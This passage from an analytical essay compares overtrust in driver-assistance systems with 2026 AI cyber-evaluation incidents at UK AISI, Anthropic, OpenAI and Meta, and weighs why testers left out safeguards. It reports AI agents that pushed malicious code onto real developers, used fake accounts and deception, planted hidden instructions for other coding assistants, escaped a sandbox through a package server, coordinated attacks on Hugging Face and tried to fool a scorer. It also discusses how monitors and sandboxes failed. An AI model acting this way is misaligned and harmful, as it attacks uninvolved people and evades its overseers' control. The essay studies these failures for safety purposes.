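Four months later, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened another into whether the update was adequate. Cars with the update were still crashing, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Careless drivers most need this kind of protection but are less likely to turn it on and keep it on.

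The crashes investigated show that drivers misused Autopilot in ways its designer could have foreseen, which makes their mistakes a problem for the designer to solve. Uber likewise knew from its own checks that some operators used their phones. The investigation doesn't show that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Showing that would require knowing how often comparable drivers crash on comparable roads without it.

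### Warnings, attention monitoring and operating limits

Victor's experiments show that reminders can change what drivers do with their eyes and hands, but there is much less evidence that reminders prevent crashes. In the second experiment, a person in the back seat watched the driver's face and triggered the reminders, so a poor sensor can't explain the crashes there. More urgent warnings don't guarantee attention either. The most distracted group in the Pilot Assist study drove after Volvo had changed its hands-on-wheel warning so that the icon turned from amber to red and pulsing tones replaced repeating ones. However, that group differed from the others in so many ways that the study can't isolate the effect of the warnings.

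Driver-monitoring sensors that measure force on the steering wheel can't detect whether the driver is looking at the road. A driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* also said it was hard to get Autopilot to register that someone was holding the wheel without accidentally switching it off. Eye-tracking cameras come closer to measuring attention, but they don't measure what the driver expects the car to do.

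*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, published by IIHS, found that many cars did not adequately check whether drivers were watching the road or ready to take control. Many gave reminders that were too late or too weak, and many let people use the automation without a seat belt.

Monitoring is more effective when it leads to a consequence. Some systems lock out drivers who ignore their alerts, and Fierce Sensors' *Many US drivers treat their partially automated cars as fully self-driving* reports that 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users in the IIHS survey had experienced a system switching off and not restarting. That figure doesn't show whether lockouts change what drivers believe about their cars. Lockouts may reduce harm even if they don't change those beliefs, because the driver has to drive without the system.

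After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when an operator looked away for several seconds. It also brought back the second operator. The NTSB approved of both changes. Uber was by then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so it is unknown whether the changes would have prevented another death.

Uber had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which shortens the stopping distance even if the operator is inattentive or the computer makes an error. With the braking that police measured at the crash site, a car needs about 74 feet to stop from 45 mph but only 23 feet from 25 mph.

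Limits on where a system operates have a similar appeal, because a system that refuses to start on an unsuitable road removes the need to trust the driver's judgement about that road. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB asked manufacturers to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. The case for restricting systems rests mainly on the argument about drivers' judgement, as none of the driver studies here compared similar cars with and without such limits.

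Geographic limits do not remove hazards inside the permitted area. Super Cruise works only on roads that General Motors has mapped, yet its users were the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Uber's system could start only on routes the company had mapped in advance, and the Tempe crash happened on one of them, at a speed and in weather that Uber allowed. The limit worked as intended, but the permitted area included a road that people crossed on foot.

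The strongest evidence from crash rates favours automation that steps in when the driver fails. Reagan and colleagues cite repeated findings that crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking reduce crashes. IIHS reported in 2020 that neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown a comparable benefit from systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver supervises. In Tempe, Uber had switched off a crash-avoidance system and was testing a system that relied on a person to catch its mistakes.

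## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 cyber evaluation

Like Uber, AISI ran a test that could affect strangers, with some of the usual protections switched off. Uber had at least put someone in the driver's seat, whereas AISI had nobody watching its agents as they worked. AISI seems to have had different reasons for omitting different safeguards, so whether trust in the models' values explains an omission has to be judged case by case.

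### A routine comparison

UK AISI tested seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. According to OpenAI, the agents had to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. Because the exercise was about the ranges, staff may have thought less about what the models could do outside them, though this is speculation.

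AISI gave the agents open internet access because they needed to download tools and a human attacker would have had it too. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, one kind of provider safeguard. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests at the time.

OpenAI says AISI intended to ban the agents from interacting with any system outside the range. That can't have been the whole rule, since the agents had to contact outside systems to download their tools. The actual rule must have been closer to "use the internet to get what you need, but don't attack or deceive anyone on it". The prompt didn't include that rule and only listed permitted and forbidden targets.

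### What the agents did

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The figure of nine runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other figures come from AISI. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. The other five models had fewer than nine runs each on average, which is too few to conclude that any of them stays in bounds.

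One Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the 19 actions in a single sustained attack. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then decided that its target got software from GitHub, a website where developers share code, and looked for a project to tamper with. It chose one belonging to a developer with no connection to the test, submitted malicious code, emailed the developer to urge approval and used fake accounts to vouch for the change. Mythos 5 agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants.

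GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. It used a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public, and it made a server containing attack code accessible from the internet, though the set-up didn't work.

The ten runs were not all independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol's only bad run therefore depended partly on another agent's earlier misconduct. AISI had isolated its agents from its other systems, but they could still leave messages and accounts for one another on the open internet.

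AISI wrote in August that no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic later examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs and found that in six of them the model had repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. Both statements could be true if that computer was the agent's own machine inside the sandbox.

### An alert after three days

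On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) the same day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

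An hour is a fast response, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Willison describes AISI's diagram of the worst run, which covers 34.5 hours. That run ended when the agent reached its limit on how much text it could process, according to XenoSpectrum, so the alert may not have cut it short. AISI was also lucky that the agent used Tor, which set off the alert. Staff had to search the transcripts over the following hours and days to find the other cases.

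People outside AISI stopped the worst attack. A member of the public suspected the code, opened it in an isolated environment, and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent briefly gained access to that environment. It denied the accusation and used a fake reviewer to support its denial. It then replaced the harmful code with a new version that was also harmful, while claiming to have corrected an accident, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes. The project's maintainer still refused the change.

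AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because of "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". An evaluator can't rely on a stranger being suspicious, and this stranger didn't know that a government test was under way.

### Mistakes in the task and a persistent agent

AISI's post gives four explanations, and its technical report lists five possible factors. One is that in some runs the prompt mistakenly barred the agent from the network it needed for the intended solution, leaving no permitted way to finish. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. The mistake may well have contributed, but it isn't evidence of what the testers believed about the models' values. It also can't be the full explanation, because some agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions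 they needed to solve the task properly.

Another explanation is that the agent kept looking for ways to reach its goal that its operators had not intended. This describes the agent's behavior, so it matters here only if AISI should have expected it. AISI had some warning, because it had recently reported that every frontier model it tested for cheating had cheated, as The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* points out.

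AISI's staff are therefore unlikely to have simply assumed that a model with alignment training would follow the rules. They may have held a narrower belief, that a model willing to cheat on a test would still not attack a stranger. This is what Lee and See call trust with high functional specificity, and it is a sensible kind of trust, although the belief was wrong for Mythos 5.

The disabled classifiers are the one factor in the technical report that the post doesn't list separately. Switching them off is normal in a capability evaluation and doesn't show trust in the models' values either.

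### An old judgement about the internet

UK AISI had judged an open network to be an acceptable risk, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

This is different from trusting a model's values. An agent with an open internet connection may leave strangers alone because it is unwilling or unable to attack them, and AISI's wording is about ability. An agent that can't get past a website's sign-up checks can't invent people to vouch for its code, however bad its values are. The open network may have been reasonably safe with weak models because of their limited ability rather than their alignment training, and that protection disappeared as the models improved. A record of clean runs could not have revealed this change, because it would look the same whether the agents were well behaved or incompetent.

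Later experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that incompetence can explain much apparent restraint. The researchers put models in simulated hacking exercises and read the models' reasoning in cases where they held back from attacking outsiders. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are less capable than the models that caused AISI's incident, their reasoning mainly concerned practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. The reasons were often mixed and hard to classify, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in these exercises, and a tester who looked only at that result would have judged its values more favorably than its reasoning justified.

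So the open network is mainly evidence of an outdated risk judgement, and only indirectly of trust in the models' values. Once the models could attack strangers, only their unwillingness to do so protected anyone. By leaving the network open, AISI came to depend on that unwillingness, even if nobody had decided that the models' values were good enough. The tester in the invented exercise, who opened a firewall and forgot what it had been protecting, ended up in the same position.

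An important difference from that example is that AISI's cyber tests normally allowed open internet access, and nothing suggests that the institute relaxed an earlier, tighter limit.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. If a general faith in alignment training had shaped its choices, it would probably have left those networks open too. The contrast suggests that AISI left the network open in the cyber evaluation because of the demands of cyber testing. However, the other evaluations may have had little need for the internet, in which case restricting it was easy and shows little about trust.

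### No one watching

The lack of live monitoring is harder to explain. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared this failure: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the test as a whole "good science and reasonable practice" but thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

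AISI doesn't explain in its post why it had no live monitoring before the incident. Staff may have trusted the models not to do anything worth watching. They may also have thought that general security monitoring was enough, or had no engineers free to build anything better. AISI introduced live monitoring within about two months of the incident, so the task was feasible, but by then several teams were working on security and the riskiest tests were on hold.

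### The missing prohibition

AISI mentions alignment training in only one of its explanations, the one for why the testers set no rule against exploiting the open internet or using social engineering.

The prompt gives this explanation some support, because it is the kind one would expect the testers to write if they were relying on the models' values. It listed systems that were off limits, which an agent could not have worked out from good character alone. It did not tell the agent to avoid attacking or deceiving people who had nothing to do with the exercise, a limit that an agent with good values ought to supply for itself. People brief a trusted colleague in much the same way, explaining the arbitrary rules and leaving the moral ones unsaid.

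AISI had not anticipated that agents would use their internet access to target real people, and it had never before seen a model try social engineering on them. It may therefore have left out a rule against this because it hadn't thought of the danger, rather than because it trusted the model.

After the Asiana crash, the pilots told investigators what they had expected the autothrottle to do. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, so the closest thing to such testimony is one sentence the institute published a week after the alert. The sentence is the institute's own explanation of its mistake, and it makes the mistake sound reasonable.

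### Would a rule have stopped the attack?

According to XenoSpectrum, the instructions in ten Mythos 5 runs wrongly excluded the network needed for the solution, and in seven of them the agent tried to attack by the forbidden route anyway. Its disregard for a written limit seems discouraging, but obeying would have meant failing the task, and the agent might have suspected that the exclusion was a mistake. Breaking a faulty rule inside a simulation is also less serious than breaking a sound one that protects a stranger.

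Järviniemi and colleagues tested something closer to the missing rule. They edited the notes Mythos 5 was working from, then let it continue in a simulation from the moment before it submitted the malicious code. In one version, they added 16 clarifications indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

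The prohibition therefore had a much larger effect than the facts did. It was also unusually specific, because the experimenters already knew which attack to forbid, whereas the testers in July would have had to write a general rule in advance. But their rule would have been in the task prompt from the start, before the agent had spent hours on a plan. It would probably have made the attack much less likely without ruling it out, so the testers should have included it but not relied on it while the network was open.

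### Did the agent know its targets were real?

In August, AISI called the evidence on this mixed. The agent wrote in its reasoning, as quoted by iTnews, that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it treated the developers it found there as part of the exercise.

The agent's own summaries may have reinforced the mistake. When a run grows too long for a model to process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. In this run, the summaries used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the agent could later have read its own early guess as an established fact.

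Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that an honest mistake fully explains the agent's behaviour. If it did, one could argue that the agent only lacked information and that its values never failed. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real, it often concluded that someone had planted the developer as a target because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. They counted 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, which was that the developer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that they had to rely on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

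The uncertainty affects the diagnosis of the agent more than the diagnosis of the testers. AISI needed its agents to leave strangers alone, which requires an agent to be unwilling to harm strangers and able to recognise them. Trust can be misplaced in an agent's judgement as well as in its values, so a tester who is right that the agent is unwilling to harm strangers, but hasn't considered whether it can recognise them, still trusts it more than its reliability warrants.

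### Realism and common practice

Cyber testers have a reason unrelated to trust for giving models internet access. A model that can't look anything up or download a tool may score lower than it would when used by a criminal, and governments use these scores to prepare for criminal use. Irregular, a testing company involved in other incidents that summer, also maintains that a full test of cyber capabilities requires internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

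The wish for a realistic test explains AISI's open network better than its other omissions, and it is a poor explanation for the lack of live monitoring. Restricting the network makes a test less like a real attack. A rule against targeting real people reduces realism much less, because testers can put simulated employees inside the range for the agent to deceive. Live monitoring doesn't reduce realism at all, as long as the agent can't detect it.

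AISI also described its configuration choices as common practice in frontier AI evaluations. That makes it less likely that anyone at the institute judged the models' values sufficient, since staff can adopt a customary set-up without considering why it is safe. But common practice doesn't make the set-up any safer, just as Boeing's assumptions about pilots were no safer for being in line with regulators' guidance. A whole field can overtrust a technology while each organisation is reassured by what the others do. AISI was better placed than most to question the custom, because its own sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation.

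Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, would emphasize choices like these. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, adding that talk of an AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident. This is a useful corrective, but AISI had asked its agents to hack a simulated network, and in the great majority of runs they did only that. The testers' decisions explain how an attack on outsiders was possible, but not why Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in only one of 35 under the same arrangements.

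### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it had made the promised changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluation work. Under the plans in the August post, cyber tests would no longer have internet access by default, and staff would have to justify it. Monitoring built for the evaluation would be able to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happened. Designers would assume that a capable model might exceed its remit, and extra checks would confirm that each task could be solved by the intended route.

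Changing the default is the most direct way to correct an outdated judgement, because someone then has to make the case for open access again. It will work only if people take that review seriously. The shuttle engineers also held reviews, and each one made it easier to accept the damaged seals at the next.

The August list doesn't mention adding the missing prohibitions to prompts, though the new checks on how staff specify tasks could cover that. It focuses on barriers that work whatever the model decides. In October, AISI (2026) wrote more strongly that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. By December, AISI was stating in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "alignment is not solved" and citing its own incident as part of the case for oversight. These statements are far from the view that a model with alignment training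 might not need an instruction against attacking people. But AISI made them after the incident, so they are poor evidence of what its staff thought in July.

AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. The audit could help to settle whether its old judgement about internet access was ever sound. If AISI finds that earlier models stayed within bounds, the judgement was reasonable at the time and later became outdated. If it finds that they attacked outsiders, the judgement relied on a mistaken belief that they had not.

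### The independent review

AISI said in August it intended to work with METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models and investigates incidents, on an independent review. The two were still deciding its scope. By late October, AISI was giving METR the transcripts and access it needed, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR covering four incidents in tests built by an evaluator other than AISI.

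METR also runs evaluations, so it is closer to a peer of AISI than the NTSB is to an airline. That should help it recognise which of AISI's choices were ordinary, but may also make it harder for METR to question customs the whole field shares. The transcripts will let METR check AISI's counts and its interpretation of the agents' reasoning, but not what the testers were thinking when they designed the exercise. For that, METR would need the risk assessment used to approve open internet access, the prompts from earlier tests, and any record of discussions about what to forbid the agents from doing.

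## Other evaluation incidents of 2026 and what their evaluators relied on

AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet. Models also attacked outsiders during cyber tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in 2026, but these companies had meant to keep their agents off the open internet. Overtrust in alignment training explains their cases less well, because the testers were relying mainly on a sealed sandbox.

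### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic's four incidents happened in seven runs of capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test models before release. In each run, a single agent worked for about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it regarded its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
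| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company and gained access to a live production database | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems | Kept describing it as simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Thought it was simulated, then concluded that it was real and stopped |

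In the Opus 4.7 incident, Irregular had invented a company for the agent to attack, but a real website had the same name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because the website was not widely known. When agents had trouble reaching the simulated company, some found the real website.

The models had their usual safety training but ran without provider safeguards. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. According to Irregular, the instructions in the exercise with the shared name gave the internal addresses where the agent should find its target. But giving those addresses did not forbid the agent from looking elsewhere.

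The missing limits do not necessarily reflect trust in the models' values, since neither company knew that the network was open. Anthropic also said that a test range full of invented companies may look low-risk because nothing in it is real. A month later, it admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment, and that it had also needed explicit boundaries in the prompt, checks that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene.

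It is less clear how the network came to be open. Anthropic called the problem both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular said the access was unintentional, but argued that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. If the cause was a wrong setting that nobody noticed, nobody's opinion of the models contributed to it. If someone at Irregular opened the network deliberately and Anthropic never heard about it, that person was in much the same position as AISI's testers, and it would be worth knowing what that person expected the agents to do. Anthropic's statement that neither company knew of the access makes the unnoticed setting more likely.

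### Months without detection

The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover any of the incidents until July. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had found three by the next day. By the end of July it had managed to reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and only six of them, or about one in 23,500, were part of the three incidents. Irregular says such behaviour occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of its 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. The reviewer would then have had to recognise that an attack was real in a transcript where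 the attacks were supposed to be simulated.

The July search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. When an automated search finds nothing more, people can easily take that as evidence that no other incidents exist. Anthropic had at least warned in July that its account might change.

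Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a scan that catches only 80% of incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time, and the people who designed this scan already knew what those four looked like.

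### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It thought so because the models had been given false information and could reasonably mistake real systems for part of the simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped after realising that its target was real.

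This diagnosis relied heavily on what the models had written. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as failures of both security and alignment. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

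Anthropic now identified two problems with the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Part of the evidence came from experiments in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw individual results from the incident out of context and usually recognised that they came from real systems. Further experiments suggested that the internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck.

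Accepting the models' stated beliefs without question was misplaced trust. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model's judgement had failed, but relied mainly on the model's own account of that judgement. A model that rationalizes a convenient conclusion will produce a written argument for it, which may well be persuasive. It is automation bias to rely on that argument instead of looking for other evidence.

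The same transcript contained other evidence. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then went to great lengths to get an account to publish it from, including looking for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic itself said in July that a human would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test. Opus 4.7 was a problem for the July diagnosis even if one believed everything it wrote, because it recognised in all four runs that the company was real and didn't stop.

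Anthropic attributes its mistake partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, and it published only a week after starting its search. The July diagnosis was also more comfortable for a company that sells these models, although Anthropic overturned it within two months.

The September diagnosis is less certain for some models than for others. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak evidence that its statements didn't match its internal representations.

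The revision affects whether Anthropic can be said to have overtrusted its models. If the July diagnosis was right, the models' values worked about as well as one could expect given false information, and trusting them was not the mistake. If the September diagnosis is right, those values were less reliable than Anthropic had thought. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so it probably trusted the models too much. But this doesn't show that it left out safeguards because of that trust. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

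### OpenAI and its sandbox

OpenAI's incident happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet and separate from one another, but they could get software from a package server that OpenAI ran internally. They used this server to exchange messages and to get out of the sandbox.

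Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents mostly wanted to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

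OpenAI relied mainly on the sandbox. It left out the filters, the more detailed instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that it uses for customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already had monitors that read models' reasoning, which covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got around its restrictions by combining several previously unknown flaws in the package server.

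Trust in alignment training probably doesn't explain these choices. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent, among other things, and says that its research work often lacks the safeguards of its products, including some of the model training. Relying on such a model's values would have been strange, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

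Values did stop a few agents, which read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to join. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was out of scope. Values are a weak barrier when hundreds of agents can share what they find. Even if nine in ten had declined, more than 50 would still have taken part.

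Impossible tasks made the problem worse, as they probably did at AISI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. An agent given an impossible task needs an acceptable way to give up, and the early version of Opus 4.6 also seems to have lacked one.

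### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had several chances to discover the problem before the attack. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the package server, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

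OpenAI's report doesn't explain this advice. The staff may have seen the hacking as normal for a hacking test and thought the sandbox would contain it. They may also have lacked clear criteria for stopping a run. OpenAI has since begun to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop it.

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the package server unavailable. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level access. They took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed a shared credential and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again early on 8 July.

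The repair blocked one route, but the agents were still good at finding others. Fixing a previously unknown flaw that an agent has found in a server gives little evidence of how many others it could find. The restart therefore required more confidence in the sandbox than a successful repair could justify.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it a week earlier. Similarly, a Lion Air captain reported a fault, but the next crew took off without the information they needed.

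The main attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on the company's systems, and staff connected it to the attack the next day.

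OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it stop the run, and the people who received one on 27 June did not stop it.

Nearly all the evidence about these human decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their work did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation.

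### Correct alarms that people discounted

Anthropic's staff also discounted some correct warnings, though about training rather than evaluations. The company's automated monitors flagged training environments in which a model could cheat, or couldn't succeed without cheating, and a person had to review each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

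The reviewers had a heavy workload. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. It froze changes for about a month from April and in that time flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Anthropic doesn't report how many flags were false, so it is hard to judge how careless the reviewers were. If 95 of every 100 flags were false, a reviewer who dismissed all 100 would be right 95 times but would leave five flawed environments in training.

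At both companies, an automated system gave a correct warning and people discounted it. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call disuse, and is the opposite of automation bias. Anthropic's reviewers thought the monitor was wrong, while OpenAI's responders accepted that the agents were scanning the network but underestimated what could follow. A monitor with fewer false alarms would help Anthropic's reviewers, but OpenAI's responders had more need of a rule requiring them to stop the run.

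Dismissing the flags may also have made Anthropic's models less trustworthy. The company suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the behaviour behind its incidents. If so, a reviewer's decision during training could have weakened the models' values without the evaluation designers hearing about it.

OpenAI's handling of the series of warnings only partly resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, where each decision to accept the damaged seals built on the last. At OpenAI, different people saw different signs, and those who approved the restart apparently never knew about all of them. Only the decision of 27 June looks much like the shuttle engineers' decisions, because staff investigated a warning and let the activity continue.

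### Meta

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's systems during a test. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed that organisation's internal systems. According to Shepparton News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access.

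Meta's incident should not count as an independent case. Irregular writes that its other customers' disclosures concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's, and it traces that issue to a single evaluation scenario. In Anthropic's account, however, each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Even so, if the same mistake left the network open for both companies, Meta's incident adds little evidence about why evaluators leave out safeguards. It does show that another developer's model would attack a real target under similar conditions.

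Too little was public in early August to say what else Meta had relied on. In a letter of 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked the company what instructions the model had received, whether it had been trained not to circumvent rules, whether anyone was monitoring the test live, and who could approve running a model with fewer safeguards.

### Rival explanations

When one company writes the prompt and another builds the network, each can assume the other has taken care of a safeguard. This explanation fits the Irregular incidents well, and Irregular now plans to document each exercise's set-up more clearly with its customers. It can't explain OpenAI's incident, since OpenAI ran the test itself. It only partly explains what happened at Anthropic, which also found misconfigured sandboxes in its internal evaluations, though none of these led to outside harm. If handovers between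 companies were the main cause, Anthropic's internal tests should have had clearer limits and better monitoring than those it ran with Irregular.

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves thousands of runs. OpenAI restarted its tests about two days after discovering that agents had compromised its server. Haste could explain why people didn't read logs or verify a network, but it doesn't explain well why they left out a rule that takes a minute to write. One could test this explanation by checking whether evaluations with longer deadlines had the same gaps.

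AISI allowed internet access to make its tests realistic, and Irregular makes a similar argument. But Anthropic wrote in its prompts that there was no internet access, so it evidently wasn't trying to make its tests realistic in that way. OpenAI gave its agents a package server so that they could install software, which is more a matter of convenience than realism. If realism was the cause, there should be records of someone choosing the open connection and arguing that the test needed it.

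OpenAI says that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. Unforeseen capability is a plausible explanation for the original sandbox but less so for the decision to restart, because by then agents had reached the internet and taken over a server. It explains even less at Anthropic, whose models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Irregular thought that most leading models could have broken into the company with the shared name. Anthropic was surprised that its models had an internet connection, not that they could attack a poorly protected website.

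Any of these explanations could be true alongside overtrust in the models' values. For example, someone in a hurry may skip a check because the model seems trustworthy. The best way to distinguish overtrust from the other explanations might be to see whether evaluators take fewer precautions with models that have alignment training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack this training. If staff monitored these versions more closely in the same exercises, or checked their networks more carefully, they were probably relying on alignment training in the other tests, whereas equal precautions would mean the training probably made little difference to the design.

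Records from before the incidents would also help. A risk assessment that counted the model's training as a protection would support the explanation that evaluators overtrusted alignment training, while one that mentioned only a closed network would point to overtrust in containment. At OpenAI, the most useful record would be the responders' notes from 27 June, which might show whether the responders thought the agents could not leave the sandbox or would not harm anyone if they did. METR may be able to find such evidence at Anthropic, because its agreement allows employees to share confidential information and covers transcripts from outside the incident period.

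For now, overtrust in containment explains Anthropic's and OpenAI's choices better than overtrust in alignment training does. Of the four tests, AISI's is the only one in which the evaluator knowingly left a route to the open internet and has linked a missing rule to the models' training.

| Layer | AISI | Anthropic and Irregular | OpenAI | Meta and Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in values | Present, and perhaps assumed to make a rule unnecessary | Present, but less reliable than Anthropic thought | Uncertain in the research prototype; some agents declined to join | Unknown as of 7 August |
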